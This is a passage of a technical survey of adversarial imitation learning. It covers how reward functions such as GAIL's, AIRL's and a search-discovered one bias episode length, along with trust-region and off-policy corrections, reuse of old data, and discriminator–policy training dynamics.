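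If a reward r(u) increases with the density ratio u, then a small policy change that raises the average of the frozen reward lowers the f-divergence with f″(u) = r′(u)/u. For GAIL, r = log(1 + u), so f″ = 1/(u(1 + u)), which gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence up to scale. FAIRL's reward fails this condition because it increases only up to ℓ = −1, where it peaks at 0.37, and then decreases.

FAIRL can still make progress when most of the pairs the policy visits have logits below −1, as they may when the policy is far from the expert. Ghasemipour's group interpreted the shape of the curve as making the policy cover the expert's distribution from the outside inwards. In their experiments FAIRL did about as well as AIRL or better, but they used the best checkpoints, which would hide any later drift away from the expert. The two methods also needed very different reward scales. The group searched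 from 64 to 256 for FAIRL and from 2 to 16 for AIRL, and AIRL worked over a wider range of scales on the Ant task.

In later comparisons, however, Orsini's group found FAIRL much worse than the other three functions, mostly because of its results with off-policy algorithms, and dropped it from their main experiment. Chirra's group found that it performed poorly on both of their benchmark suites. Both groups suspect that the exponential term is the cause. The two-action example suggests that clipping would not fully fix the problem, because even small FAIRL rewards can be in the wrong order.

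### Why the sign matters

If the policy can affect episode length, a constant added to every reward acts as a bonus or a penalty for each extra step. GAIL's always-positive reward therefore favours long episodes, and log D, which is always negative, favours early termination.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the first case with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A second policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal.

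- The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps of both policies, so D = 1/2 and GAIL's reward is 0.69.
- The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the other policy's, so D = 2/3 and the reward is 1.10.
- The move back never appears in the demonstrations and earns 0.

With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the detour has a return of 2.44. (The paper's own figures use base-10 logarithms, which do not affect the comparison.)

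Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derived a general condition under which looping is at least as rewarding as imitating the expert. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for an expert action and zero for any other. Consider a policy that copies the expert until one step before the goal, then alternates forever between non-expert and expert actions. Its discounted return is at least as high as the expert's if γ ≥ 1 − γ², or γ ≥ 0.618 approximately. Most implementations meet this condition because they set γ close to 1.

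In some tasks, the bias accounts for much of the policy's performance. Kostrikov's group fixed D at 0.5 for every pair, so that GAIL's reward was 0.69 per step whatever the policy did. On Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the policy still reached a return of about 1,000 without using the demonstrations. This was roughly a third of the expert's return and more than behavioural cloning achieved. Jena's group found the opposite bias in simple gridworlds, where the constant negative reward from log D with D fixed at 0.5 was enough to teach the agent to reach the goal. The bias can also prevent learning when a task needs a reward of the opposite sign. On simulated robot-arm tasks that reward speed, GAIL's positive reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations.

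Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward shapes with five demonstrations per task. These are the normalised returns for six of them on five of the six tasks:

| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| softplus(ℓ) | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| ℓ | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
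| log D | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| D | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| √D | 1.08 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| exp(D) | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

Episodes on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d end early when the robot gets into a bad position, but episodes on HalfCheetah and Reacher have a fixed length. The choice of reward strongly affects performance on the first three tasks and makes almost no difference on the fixed-length ones. A positive reward is not enough, however. The reward exp(D) is never below 1, so a step that looks nothing like the expert's still receives more than a third of the maximum, and Wang suspects this harms early learning.

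The reward ℓ can fail even though it can take either sign. Jena's group call it a neutral reward and prove that an agent gains nothing by looping or stopping early if a perfect discriminator gives R for expert actions and −R for all others. Real logits are less symmetrical. Under the current policy, the true log ratio averages to minus the reverse KL divergence, so the average is negative until the policy matches the expert. An imperfect policy therefore receives a negative average reward per step, and this average is lowest at the start of training. Kostrikov's group noticed this negative bias in AIRL and saw that it makes episodes end early. Results also depend on the reinforcement-learning algorithm. On a two-legged walking task, Wang found that ℓ did poorly with PPO, which is nearly on-policy, and very well with TD3, which is off-policy.

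Sign bias can also make the expert's own policy unstable. Once the policy matches the expert, the optimal D is 1/2 everywhere and every reward function is constant. *f-IRL* (2020) uses this fact to argue that these methods do not recover the expert's reward. For GAIL the constant is 0.69 per step, so a policy that can prolong its episodes still earns more total reward by doing so, and the expert's policy need not be an equilibrium.

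### Rewarding the time after the end

The cause of the bias is an unstated assumption that everything after the end of an episode earns zero. Kostrikov's group replace it with a learned reward. When an episode ends, the agent moves to an artificial absorbing state s_a, which leads only to itself. An extra input tells the discriminator whether a state is absorbing, and all other inputs are then zero. The discriminator trains on these transitions from both the demonstrations and the policy, and the final step T of the original episode gets the return

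R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ·r(s_a)/(1 − γ)

If D is 0.5 everywhere, including in the absorbing state, GAIL's reward is 0.69 at every step forever. With γ = 0.99, every policy then has a return of about 69, however soon it falls over, so the untrained discriminator no longer gives Hopper a higher return for staying upright. Once training starts, a policy that falls early spends a larger share of its time in the absorbing state than the expert, so the density ratio there drops below 1 and the reward drops below 0.69. With this correction, the robot arm quickly learned its tasks from the human demonstrations.

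The formula multiplies the absorbing state's reward by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99, so an error of 0.1 in that reward changes the return by 9.9. This may be why Kostrikov's group found that inserting the formula directly was much less stable than letting the critic learn the value step by step.

Orsini's group, who had already dropped FAIRL, compared the other three reward functions with and without the absorbing state. Adding the absorbing state removed GAIL's lead on tasks with variable episode lengths, and AIRL's reward then did best in every environment where the demonstrations came from a trained agent. In those environments, log D was only marginally worse, but GAIL's reward fell behind on the humanoid and on a task in which a robot hand turns a pen.

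The ranking changed with human demonstrations of two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a robot hand, and GAIL's reward did best. The people could stop when they considered the task done, but the agent always had to run for exactly 200 steps, so it may have been impossible to match their state distribution. Orsini's group suspect that GAIL benefits because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded. The reverse KL divergence becomes infinite if the policy visits even one state that the expert never visits. They acknowledge that two tasks are weak evidence for this explanation, but the changed ranking is a reason not to choose a reward function on synthetic demonstrations alone.

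The absorbing state also has a weakness when an episode can end in several ways. In one of the gridworlds that Jena's group used, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. All endings lead to the same absorbing state, and because the expert's episodes end there too, the reward for that state can be high whichever door the agent opens. The discriminator can still penalise the wrong door, but only for one step, and the many rewards that follow can outweigh that penalty. In environments with such false endings, an on-policy version of the absorbing-state method settled on suboptimal policies, as did GAIL with log D, while ℓ did significantly better. These were small environments with 1,000 demonstrations each, so the result does not conflict with the failure of ℓ on Wang's walking robots.

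### A reward function found by search

Chirra's group used a computer search to look for a better function than the standard four. The search started with those four, and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote new ones.

1. Draw 20 random pairs of functions from the current population.
2. Give the language model the code and scores of each pair, and ask for a new function that combines or improves on them.
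3. Train policies with each new function on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders.
4. Score each function by the Wasserstein distance between the policy's visits and the demonstrations, which is the least average distance that one set of points must move to become the other.
5. Keep the ten best functions and repeat.

Ten rounds produced 200 candidates in three hours. The score needs no access to the game's true reward, only to the demonstrations. The winner was

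r(ℓ) = 0.5 · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1)

Since (tanh(ℓ) + 1)/2 equals sigmoid(2ℓ), this reward is D multiplied by a steeper version of D. It rises from 0 to 1 as ℓ increases and equals 0.25 at ℓ = 0. Chirra's group named the method Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning, or DAIL. On the game used for the search, DAIL's Wasserstein distance was 20 per cent lower than that of GAIL, the best of the original four, and its return was 12.5 per cent higher.

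They then tested the function, unchanged and with 16 seeds per task, on two other games from the same MinAtar suite and on five robot tasks in the Brax simulator. On the games, DAIL beat all four standard functions on every aggregate measure. On the robot tasks, DAIL had a significantly higher mean but a slightly lower median than AIRL, which beat it on Reacher. DAIL also outperformed GAIL on the search game with A2C, a policy optimiser that the search had not used.

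The gap between the two suites fits the sign-bias account. Chirra's group fixed robot episodes at 1,000 steps but let the games end early, because fixing the games' length had made performance much worse. AIRL and log D did poorly on the games. Three rewards derived from other divergences turn negative when the policy visits a pair more often than the expert does, and they scored about zero on both test games. But one of them, based on the squared Hellinger distance, beat DAIL on two of the five robot tasks.

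DAIL's advantage also depends on how the discriminator is regularised. These are average normalised returns over the three games, including the one used for the search:

| Reward | No regulariser | Weight decay | Entropy bonus | Spectral normalisation | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIL | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| GAIL | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

DAIL scores higher under three of the five settings, including the gradient penalty, the default in these experiments. With each method at its best setting, the scores are 0.96 and 0.85. Excluding the search game, they are 1.04 and 0.98, a much smaller gain than the comparison under spectral normalisation suggests.

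The reward increases with the density ratio, so by the test f″(u) = r′(u)/u it follows an f-divergence, as GAIL's does, although no convex f gives it as −f(u). Chirra's group state instead that the function does not correspond to a valid f-divergence and so has no theoretical guarantee. Like the standard functions, it does lack a guarantee under realistic conditions. The convergence argument that Ghasemipour's group give for f-divergences assumes an optimal discriminator in every round.

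### Does the proposed explanation hold?

Chirra's group attribute DAIL's success to how it rewards poor behaviour. During training on the search game, most logits lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2 that they associate with near-random play. They argue that GAIL's signal is noisy because it assigns high rewards even at −2, where DAIL's reward is almost zero. To test this, they trained policies on each of the formula's two components alone.

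| Reward | ℓ = −2 | ℓ = −1 | ℓ = 0 | Value at −2 relative to value at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIL | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.25 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 · (tanh(ℓ) + 1) | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.50 | 3.6% |
| GAIL | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.69 | 18% |
| sigmoid(ℓ) | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.50 | 24% |

GAIL's reward of 0.13 is not high in itself, but the last column supports a weaker version of the claim. In a game that can end early, GAIL gives a near-random player 18 per cent of the reward for matching the expert, just for staying alive. DAIL gives less than 1 per cent. In the component test, the full formula did best, followed by the tanh component and then the sigmoid, the same order as in the last column.

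The explanation does not carry over to every task. In Wang's experiments, √D did about as well as GAIL's reward, although its value at an estimated log-ratio of −2 is 49 per cent of its value at 0. Most of those experiments used walking robots, for which staying upright is a large part of the task, so rewarding survival may do little harm.

Chirra's group also suggest that DAIL benefits from having a reward bounded between 0 and 1. Both components have the same bounds and did worse, so boundedness cannot be the whole reason. GAIL's reward exceeds 1 only for logits above 0.54, and most logits fell below that. They also report that DAIL's policies became less random than GAIL's on HalfCheetah, and about as random as a policy trained on the true reward, which they take as further evidence of a clearer signal. But a policy can consistently choose bad actions, so the returns are better evidence.

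DAIL's near-zero reward for poor behaviour could be a problem when the policy is far from the expert. For very negative logits the reward shrinks like exp(3ℓ), so at ℓ = −10 it is about 10^−13, compared with 5 × 10^−5 for GAIL. Few logits fell below −2 on the search game, where the discriminator had a gradient penalty, but a discriminator that separates expert from policy more sharply would leave DAIL with almost no reward signal at the start of training.

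## Optimising a policy against a reward that changes with it

Even with a perfect discriminator and a well-chosen reward function, training can make the policy worse. The density ratio ρE/ρπ describes the policy that supplied the data, but reinforcement learning uses it to choose a different policy.

### What the frozen reward leaves out

In the two-action example, the expert goes left 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent. A policy that starts at 50/50 and fully maximises its reward will then always go left, which makes the density ratio for going right infinite. To keep the ratio finite, suppose the policy keeps at least a 1 per cent chance of each action and fully maximises the newest logit in every round.

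| Round | Policy (left/right) | Logit, left | Logit, right | Reverse KL from expert (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50/50 | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 99/1 | −0.21 | 3.00 | 0.181 |
| 3 | 1/99 | 4.38 | −1.60 | 1.540 |
| 4 | 99/1 | −0.21 | 3.00 | 0.181 |

The policy swings between the two extremes forever. The logits are exact in every round, so better ratio estimation would not help. Any other reward that increases with the ratio produces the same cycle, because only the order of the two rewards matters here.

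A short identity shows what goes wrong. Let ρ_old be the occupancy measure of the policy that supplied the data, and let ℓ be its exact log density ratio. For any new policy,

KL(ρ_new‖ρE) = KL(ρ_new‖ρ_old) − average of ℓ under ρ_new

Maximising the frozen reward optimises the last term but ignores KL(ρ_new‖ρ_old), which measures how far the policy has moved. In the step from 50/50 to always left, the average reward is 0.470 and the omitted term is 0.693. The new divergence is therefore 0.693 − 0.470 = 0.223, exactly the same as before the step.

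For small steps, the omitted term is roughly quadratic in the step size. Halving the step halves the gain in reward but cuts the omitted term to about a quarter, so a small enough step in an improving direction always brings the policy closer to the expert.

### A penalty for leaving the old policy

The natural repair is to subtract the missing term from the objective. With a single state, the policy then maximises the average of ℓ minus KL(π‖π_old), and the solution is

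π ∝ π_old · exp(ℓ)

Since exp(ℓ) is πE/π_old, multiplying π_old by exp(ℓ) gives the expert's policy. Starting from 50/50, the new probabilities are 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so one round is enough to recover the expert's policy.

This solution depends on an accurate ratio. If the discriminator's logit has an error e, the new policy is proportional to πE · exp(e). Errors change the policy only when they differ between actions, because an error shared by every action cancels in normalisation. If the logit for going right is too high by 1, the policy becomes about 60/40.

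The two bell curves from the discussion of ratio estimation show how serious this can be. Suppose the action is a number x, the old policy follows N(−m,1), and the expert follows N(m,1). The true logit is then a line of slope 2m. A discriminator with half that slope moves the policy to N(0,1), halfway to the expert. One with double the slope moves it to N(3m,1), overshooting the expert by 2m, the same distance by which the old policy fell short. Both discriminators had an excellent classification loss at m = 3.16.

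A heavier penalty dampens some of this. If the KL term has weight λ, the new policy is proportional to

π_old^(1 − 1/λ) · (πE · exp(e))^(1/λ)

With λ = 10, each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap in log-probabilities, so it takes 22 rounds to reduce the gap to a tenth of its original size. If the errors are independent across rounds, they partly average out, and the variance they cause in the policy's log-odds settles at 1/(2λ − 1), or one nineteenth, of its value with λ = 1. But if the same error e recurs in every round, the policy ends up at πE · exp(e) for any λ. The discriminator is trained on the same few demonstrations in every round, so some of its errors are likely to recur.

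### A bound that allows large steps

With many states, KL(ρ_new‖ρ_old) depends on which states the new policy will visit, which is unknown until it runs. Arenz and Neumann replace this divergence with an upper bound that is easier to compute, the KL divergence between the two policies' trajectory distributions. It is an upper bound because a whole trajectory contains at least as much information about which policy produced it as a single state-action pair does. The environment's unknown transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel and leave only action probabilities.

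Their method, non-adversarial imitation learning, repeats three steps.

1. Collect data with π_old and train a discriminator to estimate ℓ.
2. Find a policy with a higher value of the average of ℓ minus the trajectory divergence from π_old.
3. Make this policy the new π_old.

At π_old the penalty is zero, so the objective equals the negative reverse KL divergence from the expert. For every other policy, the objective is at most that policy's own negative divergence. Any policy with a higher objective value than π_old must therefore be closer to the expert, however far it is from π_old. The same reasoning justifies the expectation-maximisation algorithm. The usual adversarial argument has no such bound and guarantees progress only for sufficiently small steps.

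Arenz and Neumann prove that their method converges to a stationary point of the reverse KL divergence if the density ratios are exact, though this point may not be the best policy. The proof also assumes that the improvements do not shrink so fast that the policy stalls early. It is an open question whether a similar bound exists for other divergences.

The published objective also contains a mistake. The divergence between two trajectories is the sum of the action divergences over all the steps, but the paper's formula uses their discounted average. This makes the penalty too small by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is the average length of an episode in the paper's setting. The guarantee can therefore fail when there are several states, although the smaller penalty is exact when there is only one.

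Suppose the first choice of left or right determines every later state, and γ = 0.5. The best policy under the published objective is proportional to π_old · exp(2ℓ). One round takes the policy from 50/50 to about 94/6, and the next takes it back to 50/50. In the second round, the reverse KL divergence rises from 0.081 to 0.223 nats even though the policy scores better under the published objective. With the missing factor restored, the policy reaches 80/20 in one round. At γ = 0.99, the penalty has to be 100 times as strong as the published one.

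### What the bound says about AIRL

AIRL builds the policy into its discriminator. The logit is g(s,a) − log π(a|s), where g is a neural network. After training on data from π_old, g is approximately ℓ + log π_old. During the policy update, AIRL holds g fixed but uses the new policy's own log-probability, so the policy maximises the average of

ℓ + log π_old − log π

This is the log density ratio minus a penalty for leaving the old policy. It is the same as the published objective, and Arenz and Neumann conclude that AIRL is non-adversarial and does not need small steps. But AIRL's penalty has the same missing factor, so their conclusion holds in general only with a stronger penalty. A method that uses AIRL's reward ℓ with an ordinary discriminator has no penalty unless its policy optimiser supplies one.

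Fu, Luo and Levine, who introduced AIRL, justified it by showing that its discriminator gradient matches that of an established maximum-likelihood method. Arenz and Neumann show that the two gradients are guaranteed to agree only once the policy already matches the expert, so this argument cannot explain how AIRL reaches that point. When the policy does match the expert, ℓ is zero everywhere and gives every policy the same return. But the network g has become log πE(a|s), and the expert's policy is optimal for that reward combined with an entropy bonus. A new policy could therefore learn from g.

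Arenz and Neumann tested an offline version, O-NAIL, which learns from demonstrations without running the policy. They compared it with ValueDICE, an adversarial method that can also learn offline, on four simulated robots, and tuned both methods. On HalfCheetah, O-NAIL did best with 10,000 policy steps and 1,000 critic steps per round, while ValueDICE did best with 1 policy step and 5 critic steps. O-NAIL also seemed to perform better, although Arenz and Neumann caution that neither method used regularisation and that they did not design the experiment to show a practical advantage.

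These runs started from a policy trained by behavioural cloning. When they started from a random policy instead, O-NAIL learned nothing with the same settings, while ValueDICE did about as well as before. Arenz and Neumann explain that training a discriminator for many steps on two non-overlapping distributions produces a sharp boundary with no useful slope on either side. Large policy steps therefore need accurate ratios, which are hardest to get when the policy is still far from the expert.

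### Limiting the reward update instead

Another way to keep the policy and reward aligned is to limit how much the reward can change. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) does this without estimating a density ratio. It introduces a theoretical method, TRRO, and a practical version, PIRO.

For any reward r, let π_r be the policy that maximises r plus an entropy bonus. TRRO looks for the reward whose policy gives the highest likelihood to the expert's actions. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood is

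L(r) = J(πE, r) − J(π_r, r)

where J is the expected return including the entropy bonus. Raising the likelihood therefore shrinks the imitation gap, but only as measured by the learned reward r. The return under the true reward can still fall from one round to the next.

Each candidate reward has its own optimal policy, so computing L(r) directly would be expensive. TRRO holds the policy at π_old and uses L_old(r) = J(πE, r) − J(π_old, r), which has the same value and gradient as L at the current reward. If no state-action pair's reward changes by more than ε, then

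L(r_new) ≥ L_old(r_new) − C·ε

C = 2A/(1 − γ)² + [(5 − γ)AR + (2 + γ − γ²)A log A]/(1 − γ)⁴

Here A is the number of actions and R is the largest absolute reward. Choosing the reward that maximises the right-hand side never lowers the likelihood. The proof assumes a finite number of actions, bounded rewards and an exactly optimal policy in every round.

The likelihood is guaranteed never to fall, but only because the reward never changes, which makes the guarantee unhelpful. Changing each reward by at most ε can raise L_old by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), and C is always larger than 2/(1 − γ). The penalty for any change therefore exceeds the gain, so the best choice is to leave the reward unchanged.

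The paper mentions in a footnote that the search can get stuck at a local maximum and would then need a wider range, but a wider range does not help when every change lowers the objective. Trust region policy optimisation, on which TRRO is modelled, avoids this problem because its penalty is roughly quadratic for small steps while the gain is linear. TRRO's penalty is also linear, so it outweighs the gain even for the smallest step.

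On CartPole, a pole-balancing task with two actions, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, a change of ε gains at most 20ε and incurs a penalty of about 111,374ε. Chen, Zou and colleagues got a return of 19.1 on the task with this C, and 313.6 with a coefficient that adapted during training and never exceeded 10.

PIRO uses such an adaptive coefficient. It measures the change in reward over a sample of expert and policy pairs, strengthens the penalty when the change is well above a target, and weakens it when well below. It runs a limited amount of soft actor-critic, an off-policy reinforcement-learning algorithm, instead of finding an exactly optimal policy. No part of the theoretical guarantee holds after these changes, so the case for PIRO is empirical.

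The most informative comparison is with ML-IRL, which maximises the same likelihood with a shrinking step size but no penalty. These are average returns over five runs, with one demonstration per task:

| Task | Expert | GAIL | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 997 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 508 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 4,158 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
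| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 1,299 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| AntMaze, smallest | 35.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 25.7 |
| AntMaze, largest | 11.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8.8 |

PIRO beats ML-IRL by modest margins on the first five tasks and by a wide margin in the mazes. GAIL's very low scores on several tasks should be treated with caution, because Chen, Zou and colleagues gave all methods the same batch sizes and number of training steps, which may not have suited the older methods. A PIRO iteration took 96 to 178 seconds, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL.

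The evidence on stability itself is limited. Chen, Zou and colleagues judge it from learning curves and report no measure of oscillation. PIRO's curves look steadier than those of most other methods, but they still fluctuate on the maze tasks.

It is also unclear how much the penalty contributes. The listed settings use one reward gradient step per round. At the start of that step, the old and new rewards are identical and the penalty has no well-defined gradient. Moderate changes to the penalty's target and scaling factors made little difference to the returns. This could mean that PIRO is robust or that the penalty has little effect.

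### Stored data describe old policies

Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, attribute GAIL's heavy use of the environment partly to small policy updates that each need new data. The updates are kept small because the policy, critic and discriminator can destabilise one another, and each needs new data because an on-policy algorithm discards its data after every update.

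Discriminator-Actor-Critic (Kostrikov et al.) instead keeps past transitions in a replay buffer and trains both the policy and the discriminator on them. The discriminator is then trained to distinguish the expert from a mixture of all the policies so far, so its logit estimates log(ρE/ρ_mix) rather than log(ρE/ρπ).

Suppose the policy in the two-action example has reached 80/20, but half the buffer still comes from when it was 50/50. The mixture is 65/35, so the logits are 0.21 for left and −0.56 for right. The policy already matches the expert, yet the reward pushes it further left. With the KL penalty from before, the next policy is about 90/10.

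The mixture can even match the expert when no single policy does. If the policy fully maximises the logit in every round and the buffer keeps everything, it goes left until left moves exceed 80 per cent of the buffer, then goes right for a round, and so on. The buffer approaches 80/20, but in any given round the policy goes only left or only right.

In principle, weighting each stored pair by ρπ/ρ_mix would correct the mismatch. But this weight is another density ratio, and *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) notes that it is difficult to estimate and has high variance in practice. Discriminator-Actor-Critic omits the weight. According to the 2024 paper, this often works well but does not guarantee imitation, especially when the buffer is far from the current policy.

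Old data also help stabilise training. One new batch changes only a small part of a large buffer, so the discriminator's target moves slowly. Because the mixture covers the behaviour of all the stored policies, it is likely to overlap more with the expert than a single narrow policy would.

The critic adds a separate delay. Kostrikov and colleagues recompute each stored transition's reward with the latest discriminator whenever they draw the transition from the buffer, so the immediate rewards are current, but the critic learned its estimate of later rewards from earlier discriminators. Each critic update adds the new reward to γ times the critic's old estimate for the next state. If the discriminator changes every reward by the same amount and then stays fixed, each full pass of exact updates removes only 1 per cent of the critic's remaining error at γ = 0.99, so halving the error takes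 69 passes. In training, the discriminator usually changes again long before then.

### How many old policies a method can reuse

Earlier convergence proofs relied on data from the current policy. In *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024) ask how much old data a method can use without correction and still converge. Their algorithm runs for K rounds and updates the reward with data from the N most recent policies, all weighted equally.

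They analyse a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. The reward is a table of numbers between 0 and 1, and each update raises it on pairs that the expert visits more often than the stored policies do. For the policy, the algorithm learns a model of the environment, estimates the long-run value Q of each action and sets

π_new ∝ π_old · exp(σQ)

This has the same form as the solution with a KL penalty. The step size σ is proportional to 1/(H√K), so steps are smaller in longer runs.

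Chen, Giammarino and colleagues prove that, in any state, two consecutive policies then differ by at most about A/√K in total variation, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over N rounds, the difference can grow to about AN/√K. It can also accumulate from step to step within an episode, because a different action leads to different states. Reusing old policies is safe as long as the total difference stays small.

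The result is a bound on regret, the sum of the imitation gaps over all K rounds, measured with the single reward that makes this sum largest. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

H²S√(AK) + H√(SAK) + H²A(N − 1)√K + √(H³SAK/(BN))

where B is the number of new trajectories per round. The first two terms come from learning the policy and the reward. The third is the distribution-shift error from using old policies, and it disappears when N = 1. The last is sampling error, which shrinks as N grows because each update uses more data.

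Convergence requires the average gap per round to go to zero. Dividing the distribution-shift term by K gives H²A(N − 1)/√K, so N must grow more slowly than √K. Any fixed N meets this condition, as does N = K^0.4, which keeps about 40 policies in a run of 10,000 rounds. Keeping a fixed share of all past policies does not, because N then grows in proportion to K.

Chen, Giammarino and colleagues argue that the benefit of extra data outweighs the shift when the number of states is large. This is true of the reward update alone, where the best N is of order (S/(HAB))^(1/3). However, the full bound also includes a policy-learning term that reuse does not reduce and that is always at least as large as the sampling error. The theorem therefore shows that limited reuse does not prevent convergence, but not that it greatly reduces total regret.

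The proof also assumes unlimited demonstrations and a bounded reward table, which is less sensitive to small policy changes than a density ratio. If the probability of going right in the two-action example falls from 1% to 0.1%, the total variation distance between the old and new policies is only 0.009, but the density ratio for going right rises from 20 to 200. A small policy change can therefore change a ratio-based reward a lot, and the theorem does not cover this case.

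In experiments, reuse worked better than the bound suggests. In the first tests, an agent had to walk between opposite corners of an empty square room. With N = 32, the agent matched the expert after about 1,000 interactions in rooms of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 9 × 9 cells. With N = 1, it needed 10,000 in the smallest room and more in the others. An n × n room has n² states, five actions and episodes of 3n steps, so even with one new trajectory per round the formula for the best N gives (n/15)^(1/3), which is below 1 for all three rooms. The constants missing from the formula could explain some of the discrepancy, but the worst-case analysis probably also overstates the harm from old data. N = 4 did become slower as the rooms grew, which agrees with the theory.

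On three simulated robots, with neural networks in place of tables, every value of N above 1 did better than N = 1. The best value varied between robots without a clear pattern, and very large values brought no significant further benefit. Chen, Giammarino and colleagues report that the algorithm remains effective even when N = K, reusing data from every past policy, and they call for a sharper analysis of this case. One likely reason is that the proof allows for a policy that keeps drifting in the same direction. If the policy settles down or its changes partly cancel, even old data can resemble its current behaviour.

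## How discriminator and policy interact during training

Researchers study the feedback between discriminator and policy by treating training as a dynamical system, a set of quantities with a rule that gives each one's rate of change. The quantities are the discriminator's outputs and the policy's action probabilities.

An equilibrium is a point where every rate of change is zero. It is asymptotically stable if training that starts close enough stays close and eventually converges to it. The usual test uses the Jacobian, a matrix that records how each rate of change responds to a small change in each quantity. The real parts of its eigenvalues show whether small deviations shrink or grow, and the imaginary parts show how fast they oscillate. With eigenvalues of −0.5 ± 2i, for example, a deviation circles the equilibrium about once every 3.1 units of time and shrinks by 79 per cent each time.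 *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) states that training converges locally if all the real parts are negative and fails to converge if any is positive. If they are all zero, the test is inconclusive. The test applies only near an equilibrium, and proving convergence from any starting point requires other theorems.

### Rotation around the equilibrium

GAIL is modelled on generative adversarial networks (GANs). The simplest known example of endless oscillation is a two-parameter GAN that *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) calls the Dirac-GAN. All real data lie at 0, the generator always outputs a single point θ, and the discriminator's logit at x is ψx. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0.

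Suppose θ is positive. The discriminator learns a negative slope ψ, which pushes the generator left towards 0. The slope keeps getting steeper until the generator reaches 0, so the generator overshoots, and the same thing happens on the other side. For the standard loss, the eigenvalues are ±0.5i. The eigenvalue test is inconclusive because their real parts are zero, but Mescheder and colleagues prove that θ² + ψ² stays constant when the steps are infinitely small, so training circles the equilibrium forever.

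Finite steps can make this worse. If both players update at the same time with step size h, each step multiplies a small deviation by √(1 + h²/4). At h = 0.1, the deviation doubles in about 555 steps. If the players take turns, training settles into stable cycles instead. *The Numerics of GANs* (2017) identifies eigenvalues with zero real parts and eigenvalues with large imaginary parts as two obstacles to convergence.

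The Dirac-GAN has no damping because its data never determine the discriminator's slope. When the generator is exactly right, every slope gives the same logit at 0, so nothing pulls the slope back to zero. According to Mescheder and colleagues, Nagarajan and Kolter had already proved local convergence for data and generator distributions that have ordinary densities, given small enough learning rates. The Dirac-GAN shows that convergence can fail without such densities. Densities concentrated in a very narrow region are also a problem, because the real parts of the eigenvalues are then very close to zero.

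Imitation comes closest to this case when the expert and policy are both nearly deterministic in a continuous action space. One example is Discriminator-Actor-Critic, an off-policy method from Kostrikov and colleagues. It uses TD3, which trains a deterministic policy by following the gradient of the critic with respect to the action, much as the generator in the Dirac-GAN follows the gradient of the logit.

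### When the discriminator learns too fast

Training the discriminator to convergence before each policy update would remove the rotation, but it creates another problem. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) consider real and generated data that lie on separate sets, or on lower-dimensional surfaces that cross without lining up. In these cases there is a perfect discriminator that is flat almost everywhere on both sets. If the trained discriminator's output and slope are within ε of the perfect one's, the generator's gradient is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the generator's output depends on its weights. The gradient therefore vanishes as the discriminator approaches the perfect one.

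Arjovsky and Bottou trained an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then froze it and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 updates, even against the best generator. After 4,000 discriminator updates, the generator's gradient had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude.

GAN researchers often avoid the vanishing gradient by having the generator maximise log D instead of −log(1 − D). Arjovsky and Bottou prove that this can make the updates extremely noisy. If the errors in the discriminator and its slope are independent random noise, each coordinate of the update follows a Cauchy distribution, which has no finite variance. They acknowledge that independence is too strong an assumption, but in their experiments the gradients grew and became noisier as the discriminator trained.

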